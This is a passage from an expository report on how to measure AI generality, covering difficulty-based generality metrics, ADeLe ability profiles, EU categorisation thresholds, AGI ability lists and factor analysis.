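The same notes prove that a system can gain capability without losing generality. If the whole curve moves to the right by 4 and the system solves all the problems in the gap this leaves at the easy end, capability rises by 4 and spread doesn't change. High generality also makes a system predictable. A perfectly general system that solves one problem solves every easier one, and the more capable of two perfectly general systems solves everything the other solves. Such predictions aren't possible for the system that solves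 half the problems at every difficulty.

### Normalized generality

A spread of 2 covers a larger share of a difficulty scale that runs to 10 than of one that runs to 1,000. To compare tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues convert spread into a normalized score from −1 to +1. A score of +1 means that the system solves the easiest problems first, up to the limit of its capability. A score of 0 means that success doesn't depend on difficulty, and a score of −1 means that the system solves only the hardest problems. The researchers call any test-taker with a negative score "abstruse".

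If difficulty runs from 0 to *q*, a system with capability Ψ has a squared spread of Ψ(*q* − Ψ) when its success is constant and 2Ψ(*q* − Ψ) when it solves only the hardest problems. The published formula takes the system's actual squared spread, subtracts the constant-success value, divides by the difference between the two reference values, takes the square root and reverses the sign.

As printed, the formula fails for any system that does better on easy problems than on hard ones, because the squared spread is then below the constant-success value and the number under the square root is negative. For the tapering system in the table, that number is (1 − 25)/25 = −0.96. The natural fix is to take the square root of 0.96 and attach the sign afterwards, which gives a normalized generality of about 0.98. The four systems in the table then score −1, 0, 0.98 and +1, which matches the paper's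 description. The error is probably a misprint, since nearly all the scores in the paper are positive.

The square root makes modest scores look better than they are. With the repaired formula, a person who scores 0.31 has a squared spread only about 10 percent below that of someone whose success is unrelated to difficulty.

### Sources of difficulty

Separating breadth of success from level of success requires a measure of difficulty for every problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish intrinsic measures, which depend on the problem itself, from extrinsic ones, which depend on how others perform. The size of a maze and the memory needed to solve a puzzle are intrinsic, while the share of people who fail a question is extrinsic. In a contest such as chess, the opponent's strength can serve as the difficulty.

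Psychologists commonly use an extrinsic method called item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulties of questions together. In a simple version, the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance. An algorithm begins with rough guesses about ability, uses them to estimate the difficulties, uses those to improve the abilities, and repeats until the numbers settle.

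These estimates depend on who takes the test, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that the method needs well over 200 participants. AI systems create another problem because anyone can copy them. If a tester adds a hundred copies of an odd program that solves only the hardest problems, those problems will appear easy, and other systems will appear strange for failing them. An intrinsic measure avoids this and lets a tester calculate the generality of a single system without comparing it to others. The general factor that psychologists find in test scores, by contrast, describes a whole population.

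### Mazes and letter series

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and programs. In one experiment, 496 people each attempted 23 mazes, looking for the route through a lattice that collected the most yellow dots. Difficulty depended on the size of the maze, the density of the dots and the number of steps. Average normalized generality was 0.31, and about 13 percent of the participants had negative scores. The researchers suspect that some of these participants followed strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as always going for the nearest dots or staying near the middle.

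The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so how far up the scale a person could go did not predict how evenly they performed. However, each score rests on only 23 mazes, and random slips would weaken any real correlation.

Breadth and level of success differ most clearly in the letter series, where the solver continues a sequence of letters or fills in a missing one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used 35 such problems, with results from 48 people and 12 programs. They measured difficulty by Levin's Kt, which combines the length of a program that produces the sequence with the logarithm of its running time. The average generality was 0.41 for people and programs together and 0.45 for the people alone.

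Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet. Both reached capabilities between 11 and 12, a very good result, but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that followed this kind of pattern but failed simple ones that didn't. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared one of these programs with one person on 25 of the problems, the program had higher capability but lower generality.

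Several other programs always gave the same letter. They had low capability and, with one exception, low generality, as they should. The program that always answered "a" got a better generality score because "a" happened to be the solution to a few easy problems. A few lucky answers to easy problems can make a useless program appear fairly general.

The correlation between capability and generality in this experiment was 0.32, so more capable solvers tended to be somewhat more general. Among people alone, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.36.

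### Object recognition

For object recognition, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reused data from an earlier study of humans, rhesus macaques and six neural networks. Each saw a distorted picture of an object and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. For example, they might see a distorted zebra and then choose between a zebra and a dromedary. The humans and monkeys saw the distorted picture for a tenth of a second. The researchers used the amount of distortion as the measure of difficulty.

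Humans had the highest capability and generality, and one of the networks, GoogLeNet v3, came second on both. The correlation between the two quantities was 0.92, which seems to contradict the maze result, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distrust it with good reason. The distortions covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so a capable group's curve would still be high at the end of the range and then fall steeply, which counts as generality under the metric. The data were also group averages, drawn from 1,472 people for humans but only five monkeys for macaques. A correlation across eight groups would be weak evidence in any case.

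The results for the least distorted pictures in the same data are simpler and more convincing. Humans and monkeys always succeeded on these more than 60 percent of the time, but none of the six networks did so consistently, so the networks had gaps on easy pictures that the animals lacked.

### Atari games and chess programs

Video games have no agreed intrinsic difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived difficulty from the results of 23 AI systems that had played 45 Atari games. They counted a game as a success if the system did at least as well as a human reference player, and defined the game's difficulty as the share of systems that did worse than this player. Normalized generality averaged 0.88 and had a correlation of −0.01 with capability. When they instead ranked the systems against one another on each game, the average was 0.83 and the correlation was −0.17.

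A high average partly results from the method itself. When difficulty is defined as the share of systems that fail a game, the group's success necessarily falls as difficulty rises. If games were spread evenly over the whole scale, a system that matched the group's average at each difficulty would score about 0.82 with the repaired formula. The Atari figures are close to this, so they don't show that the systems are unusually even. The correlations near zero are more informative, because the method doesn't determine which systems have the gaps.

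Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used the 2005 and 2015 World Computer Chess Championships, taking each opponent's final score as its difficulty. According to the 2018 notes, Zappa won the 2005 tournament with a capability of 10.12, but its generality of 0.28 was the third lowest of the twelve entrants. It won every game except for a draw with Fute, which finished last. The metric heavily penalizes failure at the easiest task, so losing half a point to the weakest opponent reduced Zappa's generality much more than losing it to the strongest rival would have.

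Fridolin is an extreme case of a system that is general but performs badly. It came last in 2015, with a capability of 0.62, but had the highest generality in either tournament, 2.28. It lost nearly everything, and the little it gained came against weak opponents, so its curve was close to a very low step.

The 2015 championship row in the 2021 paper's summary table is almost certainly a copying mistake. It lists an average generality of 0.41 and a correlation of 0.32, the same figures as for the letter series. That average would put the 2015 programs well below those of 2005, which averaged 0.73, but the paper states elsewhere that generality was higher in 2015. The 2018 notes also give a higher average for 2015, with unnormalized values of 0.87 in 2015 and 0.52 in 2005. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because each tournament had its own opponents and therefore its own difficulties.

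Apart from that row, the correlation between capability and generality was between −0.32 and 0.32 in every experiment except object recognition. The experiments within this range include tests of orangutans and other primates and a second collection of video games. Together with cases like Zappa and the letter-series programs, these results are good evidence that capability and generality can vary independently. The evidence that more capable systems are typically neither more nor less general is weaker, because the correlation depends heavily on how one measures difficulty.

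### When the difficulty measure changes

The irises show this dependence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used 419 classifiers, programs that sort irises into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The data set, a standard exercise in machine learning, has 150 flowers. The researchers measured the difficulty of each flower in two ways. One was the share of its ten most similar flowers that belong to a different species. The other was the number of simple tests that a decision tree, a type of classification program, runs in sequence before it reaches an answer.

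Under the similar-flowers measure, a neural network was the most capable classifier and a hybrid decision tree was the most general. Under the decision-tree measure, a linear discriminant, which separates the species with straight boundaries, was the most capable and a support vector machine was the most general. The correlation between capability and generality also changed, from −0.32 to 0.11, although the programs and their answers were the same.

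Rescaling difficulty can change which system ranks as more general, even if the problems stay in the same order. The tapering system from the table has a spread of 1. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and half of the problems from 1 to 4 has a spread of 1.5, so it is less general. If each difficulty *h* is replaced by *h*²/10, the tapering system's spread is still 1, but the other system's falls to 0.75, making it the more general of the two. A tester therefore needs a reason to think that the step from difficulty 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. The case for equal steps is strongest for measures based on resources, such as computing time or memory.

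Two papers from late 2026 try to define difficulty measures suited to language models. *LLM Complexity* (2026) measures performance under different limits on how much text a model may generate, and defines a task's difficulty as the amount of computation needed to reach high accuracy. This measure is meant to rank tasks consistently across models and stay the same when the prompt is reworded. If it does, testers could put algorithmic puzzles and everyday tasks on one scale.

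*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) updates the letter series for 12 language models, using another language model as the reference for difficulty. The choice of reference matters here too, since with Qwen3-8B many problems received no certified difficulty, and difficulties were higher than with Phi-4-14B-reasoning. Most of the 12 models did better on the hardest problems than on slightly easier ones. Either these models have gaps in the middle of the scale or the reference model put the problems in the wrong order, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which.

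The strongest models in that test never fell below 0.8 at any difficulty, so the test captured only the start of their curves. This is a serious problem for the metric, because a system that solves every problem has a spread of zero, as does a system that solves none, and the formula makes both infinitely general. Normalization doesn't help, because at either extreme it divides zero by zero. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend tests that run from problems everyone can solve to problems nobody can. Such tests are harder to build for current language models than for rats, because the models now score near the maximum on many tests that were hard in 2025.

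### Evenness within the problems supplied

The iris classifiers, which sort flowers into three species, had an average normalized generality of 0.75 or 0.84, depending on the difficulty measure. The people in the maze experiment averaged 0.31. These scores describe how evenly each classifier or person succeeded within its own test, and the iris test contains only one task, so the higher scores don't mean that the classifiers are more general than people.

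This is the metric's most important limitation for classifying AI systems. A tester who gave an image classifier only pictures, from sharp to badly blurred, might find an almost perfect step and a generality near +1. The result would not reflect the classifier's inability to translate a sentence. The 2018 notes acknowledge this problem and describe systems that are general within a test but highly specialized relative to everything outside it. The metric therefore needs a list of tasks and a difficulty scale on which an easy translation and an easy picture count as equally easy.

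Given such a list, the metric has an advantage over a count of tasks, because the tester doesn't need to decide how to group the problems. Suppose a system solves every problem in three subject areas and none in a fourth, and all four have the same number of problems at each difficulty. Its success will be 75 percent at every difficulty and its normalized generality will be zero, even if the tester doesn't know there are four areas. The score wouldn't identify the area the system fails in, but it would show that the system fails some easy problems.

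An inconsistent system can produce the same curve. If it gets any given problem right three times in four, it also succeeds 75 percent of the time at every difficulty, even though it neglects no subject. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with ten rats that had to distinguish a new odour from as many as 71 earlier ones. Researchers usually summarize this test by a "span", the number of correct choices before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat succeeds up to its limit and then fails. But the rats' average generality was only 0.28, and most of their curves were nearly flat. They may have been better with some odours than others, or may have made occasional mistakes. One way to separate the two explanations, suggested in the 2018 notes, is to repeat each problem and count it as solved only if the success rate passes a threshold such as 70 percent. This takes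 much less work with a program than with rats.

### A second formula for spread

Dhar and colleagues credit their measure of spread to the 2021 paper, but the formula they print is different:

S² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the system's successes. The formula measures how far the successes lie from that average, whereas the original measures how far the curve is from a step.

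For a perfect step that ends at Ψ, the formula gives S² = Ψ³/12 instead of zero, so a system with a capability of 5 has a spread of about 3.2. The system that solves only problems above difficulty 5 gets the same spread, because its successes cover a range of the same width. The original metric puts these two systems at opposite ends of its scale. Dhar and colleagues write that a small spread means success concentrated on the easier problems, but their formula gives the same spread when the successes are on harder ones.

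Their spread also grows with capability, so by this measure a model that improved without leaving any gaps would appear to become more specialized. For example, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a spread of about 9.1, nearly three times that of the system that stops at 5, so it counts as much less general even though it solves everything the other does.

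## Measuring generality by the abilities a system has

A flat success curve shows that a system fails some easy problems, but not what those problems have in common. They may all involve arithmetic, or all require working out what another person believes. To find out, a tester has to describe each problem by the abilities it requires, then infer from the results which of those abilities the system has.

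### Why testers have to infer abilities

An ability such as language cannot be observed directly, unlike performance on a task such as summarizing a contract. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls tasks measuring instruments and abilities constructs, which are properties researchers posit to explain a pattern of results. On this account, a cognitive ability is a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The tasks require the ability, but it may not be enough. A driver, for instance, needs spatial ability but must also know what a red light means.

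A system can fail a task for reasons other than lacking the ability being measured, and it can also succeed without that ability. A learner who fails a driving test may have poor spatial ability or may simply not know the rules. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, within the normal human range. It recognized kinds of questions that its programmers had seen beforehand and used a different routine for each. Sanghi and Dowe insisted that it was not intelligent. An IQ score is informative about a person because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This program could do nothing except answer IQ test questions, so its score was not evidence of wider abilities.

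Some years later, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to set IQ tests for Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Detterman would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed types of test that its programmers had not seen. The condition is sensible because programmers would find it harder to build a separate routine for each type of question.

### Abilities a task requires and abilities a system can reuse

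A system can be called general in ability because its task requires many abilities, or because it has many abilities that it can use on other tasks. Driving requires vision, spatial reasoning and planning, but a system that drives well can't necessarily plan a holiday.

Hernández-Orallo gives the example of planning competitions, in which programs compete at constructing plans. The programs plan well but can't determine when a problem calls for planning, so researchers decide that and build the planning module into each application. Planning is then the program's goal rather than a resource it can use. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) likewise describes broad abilities as the basis for skill on many tasks, including tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

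A list of the abilities that driving requires describes the task, not the system doing it. To learn whether a system can reuse those abilities, a tester has to give it a different task that requires the same abilities at the same levels. This takes two separate profiles. A demand profile gives the level of each ability that a task requires, and an ability profile gives the level of each ability that a system has shown.

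### Rating the questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) produce both profiles with a method called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which they describe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in April 2026.

The method rates every test question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two are atypicality, which is how unusual a question is, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Long questions don't require a separate ability, although Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the method, refers to "18 core abilities". A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer, and is 75 percent for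 a multiple-choice question with four options.

Each scale has a written rubric describing levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three sample questions for each level. The Sally-Anne test, for example, may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to predict where Sally will look.

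Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a common rating for each question. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the scales. That is good agreement, but it can't establish that the levels are right, because there is no independent measure of how much logic a question requires.

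The ratings also show which abilities existing tests measure. The makers of one civil service examination present it as a test of logical reasoning, but it requires considerable competence in nearly every ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model that fails it may reason well but lack the necessary knowledge.

### Fitting an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models, from the small and old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, on all the questions. For each scale, they calculated how often each model succeeded at each level. A question that needs little arithmetic may be hard for some other reason, so they counted a question at level 3 of quantitative reasoning, for example, only if none of its other demands exceeded 3. They then fitted the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses, with the demand level in place of the question's difficulty. A model's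 ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. When the curve is steep, this is nearly equal to the area under it, which is how Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined capability. An ability profile is therefore a list of capabilities, one for each scale.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62 percent of the questions on it correctly. If the test repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, that score would fall below 40 percent, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability profile also depends only on the model's own results, unlike an estimate from item response theory.

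The scale is less reliable at its upper end, because few questions reach level 5 and the best models still answer many of those correctly. The data therefore do not show the level at which these models would stop succeeding. To fit the curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half the total weight. Ability scores above 5, including some of o1's, are extrapolations that depend partly on this choice. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so a current profile would need harder questions.

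The profiles differ between kinds of models. Knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering do better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Only about 300 questions test the modelling of other minds, so the evidence on that ability is limited. All of the questions are text, so the published profiles can't include seeing or hearing.

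### Predicting success on new questions

If a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0), we can predict that the model will fail, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. In practice, Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical predictor for each model. Each predictor takes the 19 numbers that describe a question and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly.

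Zhou and colleagues score these predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The weighted average over the 15 models was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the predictor wasn't trained on, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. Another predictor, which they made by training a language model on the text of the questions, also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks but only 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds on an ordinary processor for the simple predictor.

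Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably an AUROC, since the 2025 version of the paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88 percent of predictions are right.

These results support the demand ratings more directly than the ability profiles. The predictor learns from a model's past successes and failures at different combinations of demands, and it doesn't use the fitted abilities. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales alone predict about as well as the full set. The other scales may still help explain a failure, but the predictions give little reason to think that a language model has 18 separate abilities.

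The results on unfamiliar tasks matter most for generality, because they are evidence that a model's strengths carry over when the task changes. The drop to 0.75 shows that those strengths carry over imperfectly, or that the ratings miss something. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the data, since many benchmarks barely overlap in their demands.

### A framework for the European Commission

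*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) adapts ADeLe to help decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published it as outside advice, so it is not official policy.

The framework begins with a list of 14 cognitive abilities and keeps four, which it calls domains:

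- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues' selection of abilities leaves out vision, hearing, memory, planning, navigation and physical interaction, among others. They argue that a model can do many demanding cognitive tasks without interacting physically with the world, and they accept that a different selection might be defensible. Their selection favors language models. A model needs to show competence in only one modality, such as text, so a model that also handles images and speech gets no credit for the additional breadth.

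A tester first rules out any model that can't take instructions for varied tasks. The tester then runs the ADeLe tests, or equivalent ones in another modality, on the remaining models and gives each an ability score for each domain. Burden and colleagues would like to calibrate these scores against people, so that one person in 10^*l* can solve a problem at level *l* (one in 1,000 at level 3, for example). Confirming that a problem belongs at level 5 would take around 100,000 participants, so they suggest testing people on easier problems and extrapolating. Their own results use the original scale without this calibration.

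### Combining the scores

The last step is to turn the domain scores into a verdict. The framework doesn't settle on one formula but offers three averages. For scores *a*₁ to *a*₄, they are:

arithmetic mean = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4

geometric mean = (*a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃ × *a*₄)^(1/4)

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + 1/*a*₄)

A model would count as general-purpose if the chosen average exceeded a threshold. Alternatively, a regulator could set a pass mark for each domain and require a minimum number of passes. Requiring a pass in every domain is the same as setting a threshold for the lowest score.

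The choice can determine whether an uneven system counts as general. Suppose one model scores 4 in each of four domains, while another scores 7 in two and 1 in the other two.

| Way of combining | (4, 4, 4, 4) | (7, 7, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 2.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 | 1.75 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 |
| Domains at 4 or above | 4 | 2 |

With a threshold of 4, both models count as general-purpose by the arithmetic mean. The uneven model does not qualify by the geometric or harmonic mean, or under a rule that requires three passes, but it does under a rule that requires two.

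The right rule for combining ability scores depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) recommends testing whether it can. Someone who can't add, for example, won't total an invoice correctly, however well they read. Zhou and colleagues' example, in which a single insufficient ability leads to failure, assumes that strengths don't compensate. On that assumption, the lowest score is the best guide to what a system can't do, and the arithmetic mean is the worst of these measures. But a lowest-score rule is harsh, because one poorly measured domain could disqualify a model. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three passes out of four as one possible compromise.

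They nevertheless call the arithmetic mean a reasonable choice, because it is simple and gives almost the same results as the other averages for the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested. GPT-4o, for example, has an arithmetic mean of 3.90, a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.84. Whichever average one uses, eight of the models pass a threshold of 3.5, four pass at 4 and only o1 passes at 4.5. But the choice of average matters for specialized systems, and the sample doesn't include any. All 15 are language models with fairly balanced scores in these domains.

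Burden and colleagues say that a threshold of 4 seems to capture the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But in their table, GPT-4o scores 3.90 and Llama-3.1-405B scores 3.73, so both fall short. One of the four models that pass is much smaller, with 14 billion parameters, and was trained by DeepSeek on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. It would be strange to classify this model, but not GPT-4o, as general-purpose.

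A threshold on average ability measures capability as well as generality. Davinci-002, which is the same size as GPT-3, has an arithmetic mean of only 0.90 and fails at every threshold that Burden and colleagues consider realistic. Yet Gutierrez and colleagues used GPT-3 as their main example of a general-purpose system. Dividing the harmonic mean by the arithmetic mean would isolate evenness, giving 1 when all scores are equal. This ratio is 0.44 for the profile (7, 7, 1, 1), 0.97 for o1 and 0.99 for Llama-3.1-405B, although o1 is far more capable than Llama.

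### Two lists of ten abilities

Other researchers have used longer lists of abilities to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom.

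Hendrycks and colleagues test AI systems on ten broad abilities, using tasks modelled on those psychologists set for people. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total, which they call the "AGI score".

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
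| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage means it could not retain new information from recent experience. The total still rises to 57 percent because it is a sum, whereas a geometric mean would be zero for both models. But the 10 percent maximum for each ability limits how much a high score can make up for a low one. A model far better at mathematics than any educated adult gets no more than a model that matches one. If scores above 4 counted only as 4, the profile (7, 7, 1, 1) would have an arithmetic mean of 2.5, close to its geometric mean. Capping each score therefore makes a simple sum a better measure of breadth.

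These totals describe models from 2023 and 2025, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. The totals also depend on how the list divides abilities, since three of the ten concern memory. Merging those three into one and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 65 percent and GPT-4's from 27 to 29 percent. Counting abilities therefore has the same problem as counting tasks, because the result depends on how finely someone chooses to divide them.

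In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided cognition differently, into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They treat memory as a single faculty, do not list mathematics separately, and would measure speed alongside the faculties. "Generation" covers producing speech, text, movements and computer commands, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills.

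Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what percentage of them the system outperforms. The scores for each faculty are not added into a total, which could hide gaps. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, and they expect it to struggle in at least some real situations, so this is in effect a rule about the lowest score.

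So far this measurement is only a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Percentiles also make the results depend partly on a reference population again, although an adult human population changes much more slowly than the population of AI models.

In a 2026 blog post urging other researchers to adopt its method, the ADeLe Team objects that neither list comes with general scales for rating tasks. Without such scales, researchers can't use a profile to predict performance on a new task. The criticism is fair, though it comes from a competitor. The team also plays down the choice of list, arguing that researchers can check any list by its predictions and keep the dimensions that prove useful.

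### What a general factor describes

Researchers can try to extract abilities from test results instead of choosing them in advance. In factor analysis, they start from a table of scores with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. They then look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would account for the correlations between the columns. Psychologists find a general factor, known as *g*, in people's scores on mental tests.

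For language models, the method has produced conflicting results. The ADeLe Team reports that in 2023 Burnell and others found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found a single general factor that year. In 2025 Burnham, of Epoch AI, found two factors using a closely related technique. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to changes in the models studied and to narrow sets of benchmarks. Burnham's benchmarks, for example, mostly tested reasoning and mathematics.

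Whether test scores show a general factor depends on which models are tested. Suppose that three models score 20, 50 and 80 in reading and get the same scores in arithmetic. The correlation between the tests is 1, and one factor explains all the differences between the models. Then a researcher adds two specialists, one with 90 in reading and 10 in arithmetic, and the other with the reverse. The correlation across all five models is −0.28, so the general factor has disappeared even though the first three models have not changed.

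Factor analysis can also miss an ability. If all three original models scored zero on a vision test, the scores would not vary, so the test would contribute nothing to any factor. The general factor would still explain every difference between the models, even though none of them could interpret images. The same happens with an ability that every model has equally.

A strong general factor therefore means that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. One likely reason is that training larger models on more data improves many abilities at once. The factor doesn't show that any particular model is equally strong in every ability, and it can't be calculated from one model's results because it is based on differences between models.

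Models whose abilities are "jagged", or very uneven, can still yield only one to three factors, however, so the ADeLe Team goes too far in calling such a result inconsistent. The models could all share the same jagged profile, such as strong knowledge and weak memory, and differ only in their overall level. A single factor would then describe the differences between them perfectly.

### Whether there are abilities behind the scores

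Dhar and colleagues doubt that evaluators need to assume hidden abilities. They describe realism as the view that a model has an underlying set of *k* numbers and that its score on each task is a function of those numbers. If *k* = 1, the number might be intelligence, but the description also fits an ability profile when *k* is larger. They argue that scores on different tasks could be correlated because the tasks overlap in what they demand and because the same learned tendencies help with many of them. If so, Occam's razor is a reason not to add intelligence to the explanation. They accept that intelligence may exist but say that invoking it adds nothing practical to an evaluation.

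They also point to evidence that tests of intelligence are poor guides to usefulness. Models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test abstract pattern-finding, don't correlate closely with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This is evidence against using one puzzle score to measure overall ability, but weaker evidence against using a profile of several abilities, since voters may care more about clear writing than about abstract patterns.

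Defenders of ability testing reply that task scores alone explain and predict too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and contrasts it with a benchmark score, which depends on the mix of questions. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) also faults task-based benchmarks for their limited power to explain and predict. The best support for this reply is that the ADeLe predictors did better on unfamiliar tasks than predictors based on the wording of questions. Describing questions by the abilities they demand therefore has a practical benefit, which Dhar and colleagues deny in the case of intelligence.

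That success doesn't require anything inside the model to correspond to "logical reasoning". An ability score of 4.3 can summarize how often a model succeeds as one kind of demand rises, much as a car's top speed summarizes its behavior without identifying any part of the car. If scores are read this way, most of the dispute disappears. The stronger claim, that a score reveals a distinct capacity that causes the successes, needs more evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that researchers must rigorously test a theory of such capacities before they draw any inference from it.

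Abilities identified in people may also be the wrong ones to measure in machines. Psychologists worked out which questions measure which abilities by testing humans, and Hernández-Orallo warns that the same question may not measure the same ability in a machine. Reaction time, for example, correlates with intelligence in people, but there is little reason to expect this of computers. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of their scales because they consider these concepts uninformative about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same two abilities 20 of the 100 points in the AGI score, and GPT-5 earned only 7 of them. Part of GPT-5's shortfall may therefore reflect the choice of abilities more than the model's limitations.

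In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against an "ascription fallacy", which is concluding that a machine works like a human mind because it achieves human-level results. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a step toward a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of the experimental tasks, without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A close match in behavior is therefore weak evidence that a model works like a human mind.

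Burnell and colleagues avoid that fallacy by defining their faculties by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. They also expect some human faculties to prove irrelevant to machines, and machines to have some that people lack. A person who passes a short memory test can usually remember things in daily life too, because both use the same memory. But a machine may pass the test in some other way, and then its success may not extend beyond the test. Testers using these definitions therefore still have to check whether a machine's score predicts its performance on new tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did.

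Another possible response is to fit the list to the system. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) define awareness as a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They want to compare systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a neural network that reads medical images, and a fixed set of tests would not suit both. They propose testing each system in its own domain and then comparing their ability profiles, much as biologists compare crows with octopuses.

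This would extend ability profiles well beyond language models. But, as with the iris classifiers, an even result within the domain a system was built for doesn't show that the system is general. A tester would also have to test the system outside that domain.

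## Measuring generality by the outputs a system produces

Measuring generality by outputs has the advantage that testers can observe outputs directly, whereas they have to infer abilities. However, "variety of outputs" can mean the number of forms a system's outputs take, the number of different outputs it could produce, or how much its actual outputs vary. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has one form of output and 1,000 possible outputs, but its actual outputs hardly vary if people only show it cats.

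### Counting modalities

The simplest measure is the number of modalities, such as text, images, sound and physical action, in which a system produces acceptable results. A program that only draws pictures scores 1, and a chatbot that writes, speaks and draws pictures scores 3. Developers usually list the modalities in their documentation, so a tester can make a first count without running any tests.

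The number of output modalities depends on how finely one divides them, as with tasks and abilities. Speech and music could count as one modality or two, and a video with a soundtrack could count as its own modality or as a combination of video and audio.

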